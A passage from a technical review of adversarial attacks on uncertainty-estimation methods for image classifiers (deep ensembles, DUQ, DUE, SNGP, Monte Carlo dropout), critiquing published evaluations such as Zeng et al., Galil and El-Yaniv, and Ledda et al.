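Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the last row of the table comes from the corrected version of their paper. The CIFAR-100 figure is slightly above the 12.5% measured before the repeated rounds. The error may also have affected earlier stages, or the difference may be due to chance, since a test on 100 images has a margin of error of several percentage points. Checking the largest change between each saved image and its original would have caught the problem.

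The main conclusion still holds after the correction. Accuracy fell from 48% under AutoAttack to 14% under an attack designed for the defence, and recognisable gradients turned out to be poor evidence of robustness. The 14% figure is higher than the near-zero result in the first version. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, also reports a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that combines all 54 layers of its network.

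Fort also objects to the perturbation budget itself. He showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the stronger model within 8/255 and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people chose "road" for an image that was originally a house, and "mountain" for one that was originally the sea. If the perturbation also changes what people see, the model's new answer is arguably not an error. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens, and the low resolution of CIFAR images probably makes it more likely.

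### Signs of gradient masking

A gradient attack should reduce even a robust model's accuracy to a very low level as the perturbation budget grows. At a budget of 1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other. The accuracy of Boytsov's front-end models still did not reach zero at that budget, which shows that the attack was failing. This check is one of the easiest to run, and it would also suit DUQ, whose kernel can flatten the gradients that an attack relies on. None of these re-tests includes DUQ.

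An attack with less information should not beat one with more. When the gradient-free Square attack leaves 1% accuracy and PGD leaves 88%, the gradients must be misleading. Boytsov and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training and no front end, and there standard PGD was stronger, as expected, leaving 42% accuracy compared with 53% under zero-order PGD. Results are just as suspicious if FGSM finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or if adversarial images made on another model lower accuracy more than a direct attack does.

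The absence of these signs is weak evidence of robustness. Gradient attacks and Square both failed on Boytsov's lightly trained random ensemble, for different reasons, so their results seemed to agree. The gradient attacks left accuracy at 92.4%, and adding Square lowered it only to 90.8%. An evaluator who knows how the defence works can remove the suspicious component, attack what is left, and try the resulting images on the full model. This approach exposed the front ends, CrossMax and the unstable logarithms.

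It also helps to plot accuracy against the number of attack steps and continue until the curve is flat, though a flat curve shows only that this attack has stopped lowering accuracy. Zhang and colleagues planted adversarial examples near every image, which tests more directly whether an attack can find adversarial examples that exist.

### Defences that kept some accuracy

DVERGE did better than most of the ensembles in the MORA tests. With eight members and a perturbation budget of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, it kept roughly 40% accuracy or more under every attack shown, including MORA. Yu and colleagues grant that the ensemble defences they tested are somewhat robust without adversarial training, which is true of DVERGE at this budget.

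The protection shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three DVERGE networks and picked one at random for each image. At 8/255, accuracy was 43.4% under average-loss PGD and 14.9% under ARC. The original defence averages the members instead, so the 14.9% does not apply to it directly. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted another member, but almost none when the attack targeted that network itself. They found the same pattern in networks trained with TRS and ADP. These methods prevent attacks from transferring between members, which helps against an attacker who knows only one member.

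Later work has partly restored the case for error-correcting codes. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the architecture of ensembles that use these codes and encouraged more diversity among the members. They found that the changed ensembles were more robust than regular ensembles under adaptive attacks, and that a form of adversarial training made for these codes improved robustness further.

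Ensembles whose members are all robust individually have held up best, though combining the members adds little robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag adversarially trained up to eight ResNet-20 networks separately, with different starting weights, and picked among them at random. Each network alone kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a Euclidean budget of 128/255. ARC was only slightly stronger than PGD against these ensembles, so the original attack had been nearly adequate. Going from one network to eight raised robust accuracy by less than three percentage points.

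## A direct comparison of ensembles, DUQ, DUE and SNGP on unfamiliar images

The re-tests of ensemble defences all started with images from classes the models were trained on. An attacker can also start with an image outside those classes, such as a house number shown to a classifier trained only on animals and vehicles, and try to make the model accept it. A good uncertainty method should reject that image. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) tried this kind of attack on deep ensembles, DUQ, DUE and SNGP in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. No other published study seems to have attacked all four.

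### The attack and its results

In these experiments a model accepts an image if its largest class probability reaches 0.9, and otherwise rejects it. Zeng and colleagues measured the share of unfamiliar images that each model rejected, so a high rate is good. Their attack is white-box. For an unfamiliar image $x$, it looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model as confident as possible:

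$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_c\; p_c(x+\delta),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. Any class will do, since all of them are wrong. The attack starts at the unaltered image and follows the model's gradient while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. The published algorithm has no random start and no restarts, so each image faces a single attempt.

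One set of models was trained on MNIST digits and tested on notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J. The other was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, with perturbation budgets of 0.016, 0.031 and 0.063 (about 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255).

Without an attack, DUQ rejected all the SVHN images and SNGP rejected 90% of them. SNGP failed almost completely at the smallest budget, where it rejected only 2%. These are the rejection rates of the other three methods under attack:

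| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.031 | ε = 0.063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| DUE | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Taken at face value, the results show that DUE is robust, DUQ withstands only very small changes, and the ensemble unexpectedly improves as the attacker gets more freedom. On MNIST, DUE collapses and DUQ holds up better, reversing the order of the two distance-aware models. This is odd because digits and letters should be the easier pair of datasets. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call it much simpler than clothing and digits, the pair they chose for their own first test.

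The low rejection rates are more reliable than the high ones. If SNGP accepts 98% of the altered house numbers, those images already show that it can be fooled, and a better attack could only add to them. The high rejection rates for DUE and the ensemble are evidence of robustness only if the attack was strong, and there are several reasons to doubt that it was.

### Why the ensemble's rates cannot be right

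An attacker with a budget of 0.063 can make any change that a budget of 0.016 allows. Any attack that gets the ensemble to accept an image at the smaller budget therefore also works at the larger one, so the rejection rate under the best possible attack cannot rise as the budget ε grows. If the ensemble rejects 39% of the images at 0.016, its true rate at 0.063 is at most 39%. The measured values of 0.59 and 0.76 reflect an attack that became less effective as its budget grew.

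A single overlong step could produce this pattern. According to the paper's text, the attack on ensembles took one step, although the table captions give ten. A one-step attack like FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, even if the ensemble's confidence peaks much earlier. Suppose, for example, that confidence, on some suitable scale, follows a parabola along the direction of the step and peaks at a distance of 0.016. A step of 0.032 then returns confidence to its starting value, and a step of 0.064 leaves it below that value by eight times the gain at the peak, which makes the image easier to reject. Trying a few shorter steps in the same direction and keeping the best would have avoided the overshoot with very little extra computation.

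If the captions are right and the attack took ten steps, the rise needs another explanation. The steps may have been too large, but the paper does not give their size. With steps of at least twice the budget, every pixel could only jump between its two extreme values. The members' gradients might also have interfered with one another, as Strauss and colleagues suspected in their own experiment. But if the ensemble was attacked with one step and the single networks with ten, the table doesn't compare them under the same attack.

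The acceptance rule also affects ensembles differently. Their confidence is an average, so reaching 0.9 takes near-agreement among the members. If four members of a five-member ensemble are certain of the same class, the fifth must still give that class a probability of at least 0.5. An attack that fools four of the five members may therefore count as a complete failure. In an ensemble of ten, nine certain members are just enough, even if the tenth gives the class zero probability. Zeng and colleagues do not say how many members their ensembles had, so we cannot tell how strict the rule was.

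The two results tables also give slightly different rejection rates for the plain ensemble at the smallest budget, 0.39 in one and 0.43 in the other. No conclusion here depends on the difference, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points.

The ensemble's only usable figure is at a budget of 0.016, where it rejected about 40% of the altered house numbers while DUQ rejected 72%. If the ensemble faced only one step, it did worse than DUQ even though the attack on it was weaker. At 0.063, the ensemble's figure is at most 0.39 and DUQ's is 0.04, so the ensemble's lead may be smaller than the table seems to show. DUQ could still be the weaker of the two at that budget, but nobody has run the attack that would settle it.

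### DUE's flat curve and SNGP's fall

DUE's rates are suspicious for a different reason. They barely changed when the budget quadrupled, at 0.81, 0.80 and 0.82. The rate has to fall at some budget, and it may do so only beyond 0.063. But the attack may also never have had a useful gradient, and either explanation would produce the same flat curve.

DUE and SNGP approximate a Gaussian process in different ways, which might explain why one resisted the attack and the other collapsed, though nobody has tested this. DUE compares an image's features with a set of learned reference points. If it uses a kernel of the usual exponential form, $e^{-r^2/2}$ at distance $r$, the kernel value rounds to zero in single precision once $r$ exceeds about 14. An image that far from every reference point gives the attack no gradient.

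SNGP has no such dead zone. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, compute its class scores from random features of the form

$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(-Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the image's hidden representation, $D$ is the number of random features, and $W$ and $b$ are random numbers that stay fixed during training. A cosine keeps rising and falling however far $h$ travels. With 1,024 such features, the approximate kernel between two distant points does not settle at zero but fluctuates by about 0.03. Those fluctuations are errors in the approximation, but they have a slope, and the attack can climb it.

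If this explanation is right, DUE's 0.8 would be a case of gradient masking. The MNIST result fits if the letters happened to land closer to DUE's reference points, where the gradient does not vanish. A small experiment could check this by generating the altered house numbers against SNGP and testing DUE on them. Both models use spectral normalisation in the feature extractor, so some of the images might well transfer. Random starts would also help if any landed closer to a reference point.

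The digit and photograph experiments may also simply have produced DUE models of different quality. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a warning from Postels and colleagues that the reliability of these single-network methods is sensitive to architecture and training choices. Whatever the explanation, DUE holds up on one dataset and fails badly on another, which does not justify calling it robust.

SNGP's collapse needs no such caution, and it sits awkwardly with the theory behind the method. Liu and colleagues treat uncertainty as a game against nature, in which the model must do as well as possible in the worst case. The best strategy is to mix the model's own prediction with a uniform one:

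$$p(y \mid x) = q\,p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + (1-q)\,\frac{1}{K}.$$

Here $q$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to the familiar data, $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction for familiar data and $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes and a $p_{\text{in}}$ that puts all its probability on one class, the mixture reaches 0.9 only if $q$ is at least 8/9. An ideal model would therefore accept a house number only if it assigned a probability of at least about 89% to the image being an ordinary CIFAR-10 photograph.

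In the game Liu and colleagues describe, nature's adversarial moves are choices of how labels are distributed on unfamiliar inputs, so the result does not cover attacks that alter the inputs themselves. The strategy takes $q$ as known, but a real model has to estimate it from pixels that an attacker can alter.

Liu and colleagues also describe an upper limit on how far a network can stretch distances as important for adversarial robustness, because it stops the hidden representation from overreacting to meaningless pixel changes. SNGP has such a limit, but it is not tight enough. A change of 4/255 in every pixel moves a CIFAR-sized image by at most 0.87 in Euclidean distance. If unrelated photographs are about 17 apart, the attack can shift the image's typical distance from the training data by only about 5%. Liu and colleagues want the model to track distance in meaning rather than in pixels,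 but that distance hardly changes either, since a house number with such small changes is still a house number. Yet under attack, SNGP went from rejecting nine in ten of these images to accepting nearly all of them.

### How normalisation can hide DUQ's warning

DUQ's figures have a separate problem because the 0.9 rule needs probabilities, which DUQ does not produce. Valdenegro-Toro calls its kernel values pseudo-probabilities because they need not add up to one. Zeng and colleagues normalised the distance scores into probabilities before applying the threshold, which can discard the information DUQ was built to provide.

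The following calculation is an illustration, not a finding from the paper. Suppose an image gets a kernel value of 0.05 for "truck" and 0.0005 for each of the other nine classes. DUQ's own verdict is clear: the largest value is 0.05 on a scale that runs to 1, so the image is far from every class. Dividing by the total gives

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 9 \times 0.0005} \approx 0.92,$$

and the image passes the 0.9 test as a confident truck.

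Making all ten values a billion times smaller would also leave the result at 0.92. With the usual length scale of 0.1, the normalised value is a softmax of $-50d_c^2$, where $d_c$ is the root-mean-square distance from the image's features to the centroid of class $c$. Adding the same amount to every squared distance does not change this value. If nine classes are equally far away, the tenth reaches 0.9 when its squared distance is smaller than theirs by $\ln(81)/50$, or about 0.088. The model can therefore be "confident" about an image at any distance from the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues designed DUQ to avoid this weakness of softmax classifiers.

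DUQ's own score is much harder for an attacker to manipulate. For a kernel value of 0.9, the features must come within 0.046 of a centroid, and in the truck example they are 0.245 away. The fall from 1.00 to 0.04 therefore shows that an attacker can make one class look much closer than the rest, but the paper's figures don't show whether the altered images came close to any class.

The attack was also poorly matched to DUQ. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that attackers who want to evade a detector of unfamiliar inputs use the gradient of the detector's own score. For DUQ, that score is the largest kernel value. An attack on the normalised probability can succeed by moving the image away from nine centroids without moving it closer to the tenth.

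Normalisation makes it unclear how much of the decline in Zeng's table comes from DUQ and how much from the scoring, but none of this shows that DUQ is safe when used as designed. The DUQ experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) used familiar CIFAR-10 images, so it didn't test how well DUQ's own score rejects unfamiliar ones under attack.

Even the starting value of 1.00 is a little strange. In the original DUQ experiments, the largest kernel values for SVHN images were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about a tenth of the images should score above 0.9. Normalisation would lower those scores only if the other nine kernel values added up to a noticeable amount. DUQ should therefore reject around 90% of the SVHN images, not all of them. Zeng's DUQ model may have differed from the original, or it may have tended to reject images of any kind.

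Rejection rates on familiar images would help to tell these apart, but the paper does not report them. The original DUQ model's AUROC of 0.927 gives a rough idea of how many familiar images it must reject in order to reject every house number. If a threshold catches every unfamiliar image, the AUROC is at least one minus the share of familiar images rejected, so that share must be at least 7% and could be far higher. The paper does not report these rates for the other methods either. If DUE also rejected a large share of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, its steady 0.8 would be much less impressive.

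### Later attacks on the same problem

No independent replication of the comparison appears to exist. Two later studies come close in different ways, and neither repeats it.

Zeng, Yue and colleagues followed up with *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), in which they altered the training data instead of the test image. The poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so someone checking the labels would find nothing wrong. Training on them makes the model falsely confident around one chosen unfamiliar input, so it accepts that input without any change to the image or text, while its general performance does not suffer. The group tested the attack on several image datasets and on detecting COVID-19 misinformation, and concluded that leading uncertainty methods could be extremely vulnerable. This is worrying for anyone who trains on data from the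 internet, but the attacker needs access to the training set. The experiments don't show whether the earlier test-time attack was strong enough.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, returned to digits and letters. They trained a small Bayesian network on MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten units each, and altered notMNIST letters to lower the entropy of its predictions. Their attack chooses a target prediction $G^*$ and minimises the squared distance between it and the averaged prediction $\mu(x')$. The gradient is a product:

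$$\nabla J(x') = 2\,\big(\mu(x') - G^*\big)^{\top}\,\nabla \mu(x').$$

An attacker has to estimate a Bayesian network's average from sampled weights. Using the same samples for both factors of the gradient would correlate their errors and bias the estimate, so Arce and colleagues draw separate samples for each. In a deep ensemble, the attacker can compute the average exactly by evaluating every member.

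The attack, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, almost erased the difference in entropy between letters and digits. This budget is about 0.018 per pixel when spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, which is close to Zeng's smallest CIFAR-10 budget. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder than raising that of digits. The network is tiny, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones. Arce and colleagues also attacked a deep ensemble with very few changes to the method, but they present the outcome only as a plot.

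Their regression experiments compare one-step and many-step attacks. On a Bayesian network that predicts wine quality, the many-step attack reached its target at a budget of 0.5. A one-step version modelled on FGSM needed a larger budget and was less stable. This is consistent with the one-step attack on Zeng's ensembles also understating their vulnerability, although wine measurements differ greatly from images of house numbers.

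*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) describes a better design for such a test, published in the same year as Zeng's. It applies PGD attacks at 8/255 to the familiar images, the unfamiliar images and then both, and measures AUROC each time. AUROC does not depend on a single threshold, and a detector cannot score well by rejecting everything. The experiments cover other detectors, including ones based on softmax confidence and on distances between features, so the design has yet to be tried on Zeng's four methods.

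Zeng's comparison did not include DDU, and the nearest evidence comes from a related method, the Mahalanobis detector. This detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class, relative to a single spread shared by all the classes. DDU's density score is similar but gives each class its own spread. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) tested the detector on images altered so heavily that they often looked like coloured noise, although the classifier still gave the original label with almost complete confidence. He set each detector's threshold to reject 5% of held-out ordinary images, a control missing from Zeng's experiment. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of the altered images, while detectors based on confidence caught none. When Borji adapted the attack to evade the Mahalanobis detector as well, it escaped detection and remained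 just as successful against the classifier. DDU might do better because it trains its features with spectral normalisation, but a fair test would need an attack that takes its density score into account.

Researchers have paid these methods little attention since. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) overstates this neglect when it claims that only its authors' earlier work had examined adversarial robustness for epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from a model's lack of knowledge. Zeng and colleagues had attacked methods designed to express this kind of uncertainty two years before.

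## Attacks that falsify confidence without changing the answer

Zeng and colleagues made models accept unfamiliar images, for which any predicted class was wrong. An attacker can also alter a familiar image to change only the model's confidence and not its predicted class. Robust accuracy can't measure this damage because the predicted classes don't change.

### Why an attacker might leave the answer alone

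Many systems act on the confidence score as well as the predicted class. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, imagine a company that lends only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the company could raise the model's confidence in applicants who will default. If the attack also changed the model's predictions, accuracy would fall, and anyone monitoring it might notice. Changing only the confidence avoids this and takes smaller changes to the input, since the input doesn't have to cross the boundary between two classes.

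An attack on confidence is useful even when it only partly succeeds, because every wrong answer that ends up with more confidence than a right one does some harm. A conventional attack on an image, by contrast, either changes the class or fails.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues give two more examples in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*. A doctor might use a model's uncertainty to decide which automatically outlined tumours need a closer look. An attacker could waste the doctor's time by raising the uncertainty of every outline, which is called an underconfidence attack. Police might use a tool to estimate crowd size from surveillance video. If bad lighting makes the tool undercount, an attacker who lowers its uncertainty could lead officers to trust the wrong number. This is an overconfidence attack, the only kind tested in the paper.

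*Calibration Attacks* (2024) studies four kinds of attack that leave the predicted label unchanged: one raises confidence, one lowers it, one aims to maximize miscalibration, and one makes confidence random. An attacker who only wants to raise or lower confidence on every input doesn't need to know the correct labels.

### How the attack on confidence works

Galil and El-Yaniv's Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE) lowers a model's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. In one example, a network correctly labels a picture of a tank with high confidence and mislabels a picture of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, both labels are unchanged, but the network is more confident about the binoculars.

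Let $\kappa(x)$ be the probability of the class that the target model predicts for image $x$. ACE takes one step, much like FGSM:

$$x' = \begin{cases} x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if the prediction is right,}\\ x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \kappa(x)) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

If the step changes the predicted class, ACE halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times in all. If no attempt keeps the class, it returns the original image. Accuracy therefore does not change.

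In the white-box version, the attacker computes the gradient on the target itself. Without that access, in the black-box version, the attacker computes it on a proxy ensemble of other networks and queries the target only for its predicted labels.

Both versions require the attacker to know which predictions are right, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a weakness for large-scale attacks. They suggest using another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. In the loan example, an attacker might also ignore the true labels and raise confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

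### Results for deep ensembles

To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv rank a model's answers by confidence and keep only the most confident share, called the coverage. The selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. They multiply the AURC by 1,000, and lower values are better.

The scale of AURC depends on the model's overall error rate $e$. A random ranking gives an average risk of $e$. If every wrong answer ranks above every right one, the risk is 1 up to coverage $e$ and $e/c$ at any larger coverage $c$, so the average is

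$$e + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\,(1-\ln e).$$

Their five-member ensemble of ResNet-50 networks misclassified 22.4% of ImageNet's validation images. By this calculation, a random ranking would score 224, the worst possible ranking 559, and a perfect ranking about 27. The table compares the white-box results with the random and worst possible scores. The last two rows are calculated from the error rates, and the other figures come from Galil and El-Yaniv.

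| AURC × 1,000 | One network | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.9 | 65.3 | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| ε = 0.00005 | 86.1 | 74.4 | 71.2 | 68.8 |
| ε = 0.0005 | 269.0 | 176.9 | 154.8 | 133.7 |
| ε = 0.005 | 555.4 | 533.4 | 523.3 | 510.5 |
| Random ranking | 240 | 228 | 224 | 222 |
| Worst possible ranking | 582 | 565 | 559 | 556 |

At ε = 0.0005, the single network's confidence gave a worse ranking than random, while the ensembles' confidence still carried some information. At ε = 0.005, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, all four models' rankings were close to the worst possible.

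Other error measures also got worse for the five-member ensemble at ε = 0.005. The negative log-likelihood, which penalises low probabilities for the right class, rose from 0.883 to 2.204. This means the geometric mean probability of the right class fell from about 0.41 to 0.11. The Brier score, for which 0 is perfect, rose from 0.317 to 0.696.

Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that ensembles are more resilient than a single network, and that resilience increases with ensemble size. The table supports both conclusions at every budget, but at a budget of 0.005 the advantage has almost no practical value.

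A real attacker may not be able to use the smaller budgets. A digital image normally stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a change of 0.0005 is 0.13 of one level, so saving the altered image would round it away. An attacker might get around this by altering a larger image that the software then shrinks, or by feeding unrounded values directly into the model. Without such a workaround, the white-box budget at which ensembling made the clearest difference is too small to use. A change of 0.005 is about 1.3 levels, so much of it would remain after rounding.

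ACE halves its step whenever the step would change the label, so the average perturbation was smaller than the nominal budget. At ε = 0.005, it was 0.0022 for the single network and 0.0033 for the five-member ensemble. The ensemble's labels were harder to change, so the attack could take larger steps without changing them, which gave it more room to distort the ensemble's confidence.

In the black-box tests, the attacker did not need the target's gradients. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked the single ResNet-50 using ten other ResNet-50 networks as a proxy. The proxy for the five-member ensemble was either a matching ensemble of different ResNet-50 networks or a mixture of EfficientNet, MobileNet and VGG networks.

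| AURC × 1,000 | One network, ResNet-50 proxy | Five members, ResNet-50 proxy | Five members, mixed proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.0005 | 141.9 | 82.7 | 74.6 |
| ε = 0.005 | 436.9 | 279.1 | 182.1 |
| ε = 0.05 | 456.6 | 381.0 | 290.8 |

The ensemble's advantage is larger here, especially at ε = 0.005, but the comparison is slightly uneven because the proxy for the single network apparently had twice as many members. An attacker who knew the target's architecture did considerably more damage, but even the mixed proxy made the ensemble's ranking worse than random at ε = 0.05.

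All these figures probably understate the danger. Galil and El-Yaniv found that a larger budget sometimes did less harm at high coverage, and they suggest that the attack's single step may be too long. An attack with many small steps should do more harm, but they did not test one.

They also attacked an EfficientNet trained on adversarial examples and concluded that such training gave no significant protection, but their results are more mixed. In the white-box test at ε = 0.0005, the AURC rose to 144.7 for this network and 291.5 for the ordinary version, so the training roughly halved it. At ε = 0.005, the AURC was slightly higher with the training (569.9) than without it (553.3). Ledda and colleagues were more optimistic about adversarially robust networks in a later study.

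### Three ways to remove disagreement

ACE reverses a ranking by treating right and wrong answers differently, whereas the overconfidence attacks of Ledda and colleagues are designed to make a model certain of all its predictions. The models they attacked included five-member deep ensembles and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with different units switched off. Both methods produce a set of predictions, and Ledda and colleagues measured uncertainty by the variance of the set and the entropy of its average.

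The minimum-variance attack (MVA) reduces the variance directly. If $p_s$ is the vector of class probabilities from prediction $s$, and $\bar p$ is the average of $S$ such vectors, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\lVert p_s(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2 - \lVert \bar p(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2.$$

The auto-target attack (ATA) instead raises the average probability of one class by minimising $-\log \bar p_c(x+\delta)$. Here $c$ is the most likely *wrong* class, so the attack also pushes the prediction towards a wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner used this idea earlier to evade a detector of adversarial examples.

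The stabilising attack (STAB) uses the same loss but sets $c$ to the class the model already predicts, right or wrong, so it does not push the model towards a different answer.

Raising the average probability of one class toward 1 forces the members to agree. If the members' probabilities for that class average $\mu$, their variance can't exceed $\mu(1-\mu)$, so an average of 0.999 limits it to about 0.001. But low variance does not guarantee confidence. If all five members give "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, the variance is zero but the averaged prediction is still uncertain. This difference may explain why STAB reduced entropy more than MVA in the experiments.

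Ledda and colleagues ran these attacks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They used 150 PGD steps of 0.002, though about 16 steps are enough to move a pixel to the edge of the largest budget. Neither MVA nor STAB reduced accuracy on familiar images. STAB was the most effective attack both on networks trained with dropout and on networks that had dropout added after training.

ATA was slower because it first had to change the prediction. As the average moves towards the wrong class, some members switch before others, so the variance rises. It falls only once most members agree on the new class. An attack that stops as soon as the answer changes can therefore leave an image with unusually high uncertainty, which makes the model look better at flagging attacks than it is. Ledda and colleagues found that keeping the least uncertain image from the whole run, instead of the first misclassified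 one, avoided this problem.

Galil and El-Yaniv saw a similar pattern with dropout. They used variance as a MobileNet's confidence score, and a white-box attack on that variance at ε = 0.005 raised the AURC to 453. Attacking the ordinary softmax probability, with dropout switched off, raised it to 624. An evaluator who attacks only the reported uncertainty score may therefore miss a more damaging attack.

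#### Are ensembles really the least robust?

The ensemble and the networks trained with dropout started with comparable uncertainty. At 8/255, every attack reduced the ensemble's variance to around $10^{-6}$, while the dropout networks' variance fell only to around $10^{-4}$. Ledda and colleagues judged dropout the most robust method they tested and, to their surprise, deep ensembles the least robust.

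A variance of $10^{-6}$ corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.001, which means that the members' probabilities typically differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. A variance of $10^{-4}$ corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.01, or about one percentage point. The second variance is 100 times the first, but somebody reading either score would conclude that the model was certain.

The attack on dropout was also harder to carry out. The ensemble had five fixed members, so the attacker could compute its variance and gradient exactly. With dropout, each step used 30 random versions of the network and the final measurement used 100, so the attacker had to remove disagreement among versions not used in the attack. This sampling adds noise to the attack, much as random selection does, and averaging over more versions at each step might have lowered the variance further. The experiment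 shows that an ensemble's disagreement is easy to remove, but it is weaker evidence that dropout resists a determined attacker.

Variance alone is also a poor measure of harm on familiar images, because making a right answer more certain does no damage. If an attack cut every image's variance to a hundredth of its value, the ranking from most to least certain would stay the same, and a system that rejected the least certain tenth of images would work as before. But a system that accepted every image below a fixed variance would fail, because it would accept wrong answers too. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the ranking and Ledda and colleagues measured the size of the score, so their different conclusions about ensembles don't contradict each other.

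### Familiar and unfamiliar images together

Ledda and colleagues also ran a test that does depend on the ranking. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. The models had trained only on CIFAR-10, so their answers on CIFAR-100 images had to be wrong. The group perturbed the CIFAR-100 images, then measured accuracy on the remaining images as the model rejected more and more of those it was least certain about.

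With no rejection, accuracy can't exceed 40%, the share of familiar images. With a perfect uncertainty score, the model would reject all 900 unfamiliar images first, leaving only the familiar ones. If the attack completely reversed the ranking, the model would reject all 600 familiar images first, and its accuracy would reach zero once it had rejected 40% of the mixture.

Without an attack, every method detected the unfamiliar images adequately. As the attack budget grew, the dropout networks and the ensemble got worse until they began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. This reversal is stronger evidence against ensembles than the low variance, because it shows that the score became misleading in practice. It is also more informative than the test by Zeng and colleagues, who did not report how many familiar images each model rejected.

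Ledda and colleagues suggest that an ensemble with more than five members might be more robust, though it would need more computation. They did not test larger ensembles. In Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box experiment on familiar images, going from five members to ten lowered the AURC at ε = 0.005 only from 523 to 511.

For some tasks, an attacker can't remove the uncertainty without also changing the answer. With a budget of 2/255, Ledda and colleagues attacked a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph and measures its uncertainty with dropout. MVA lowered the overall variance but was less effective along the edges of objects, where the predicted class has to change abruptly. An attack that pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually "background", removed much more of the uncertainty by erasing the objects from the prediction, which a person looking at the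 result would probably notice.

### The centroid attack on DUQ

DUQ has no members whose disagreement an attacker could remove. Ledda and colleagues adapted STAB to it by pulling an image's features towards a chosen class centroid, ideally the one already nearest:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} K_c(x+\delta).$$

Their printed formula minimises the kernel $K$, which would push the features away, but their description makes the intended direction clear.

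DUQ's answer and its uncertainty both depend on the nearest centroid, so pulling the features close to a wrong centroid makes the model wrong and confident. Ledda and colleagues argue that this makes DUQ even less robust, because an attack on the prediction also minimises the uncertainty "with no additional perturbation required".

That goes too far. The two goals share a direction, but the second usually requires moving further. Suppose, as an illustration, that two centroids are a root-mean-square distance of 1 apart, and that an attack moves the features in a straight line from one to the other. The predicted class changes halfway, at a distance of 0.5 from both. With the usual length scale of 0.1, the kernel value there is

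$$e^{-50 \times 0.5^2} \approx 4 \times 10^{-6},$$

so DUQ is wrong but extremely uncertain. To reach a kernel value of 0.9, the attacker has to bring the features within 0.046 of the wrong centroid, almost twice as far from the start. DUQ's uncertainty can therefore rise before it falls, as an ensemble's does under ATA. Pulling an image towards the centroid that is already nearest avoids the problem.

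Ledda and colleagues report that DUQ had low robustness on familiar CIFAR-10 images, both to attacks on its prediction and to attacks on its uncertainty. When CIFAR-100 images were mixed in, even small perturbations made its uncertainty score less useful. They present the DUQ results as curves and give no accuracy figures in the text. They note that accuracy on the mixture did not fall to zero at larger budgets, so the attack never fully reversed the ranking. They suggest this may be because unfamiliar images start far from every centroid and are hard to move very close to one.

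#### The attack could not use its full budget

The attack on DUQ took only ten steps of 0.001. From the original image, it could move a pixel by at most

$$10 \times 0.001 = 0.01 \approx \frac{2.55}{255},$$

although the stated budgets went up to 8/255, or about 0.031. From 3/255 upwards, raising the budget would have made no difference to an attack that started at the original image. DUQ's remaining accuracy at 8/255 may therefore reflect how far the attack could move rather than how hard the unfamiliar images were to disguise.

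The paper does not mention a random start, and adding one would not have solved the problem. Suppose each pixel starts at a random point within 8/255 of its original value, and all ten steps move it in the direction that helps the attacker. Some pixels hit the edge of the budget, and the average movement in that direction is about 0.0092, or 2.3/255. The random start adds noise but, on average, no useful distance. Testing the whole budget would require a longer attack or larger steps.

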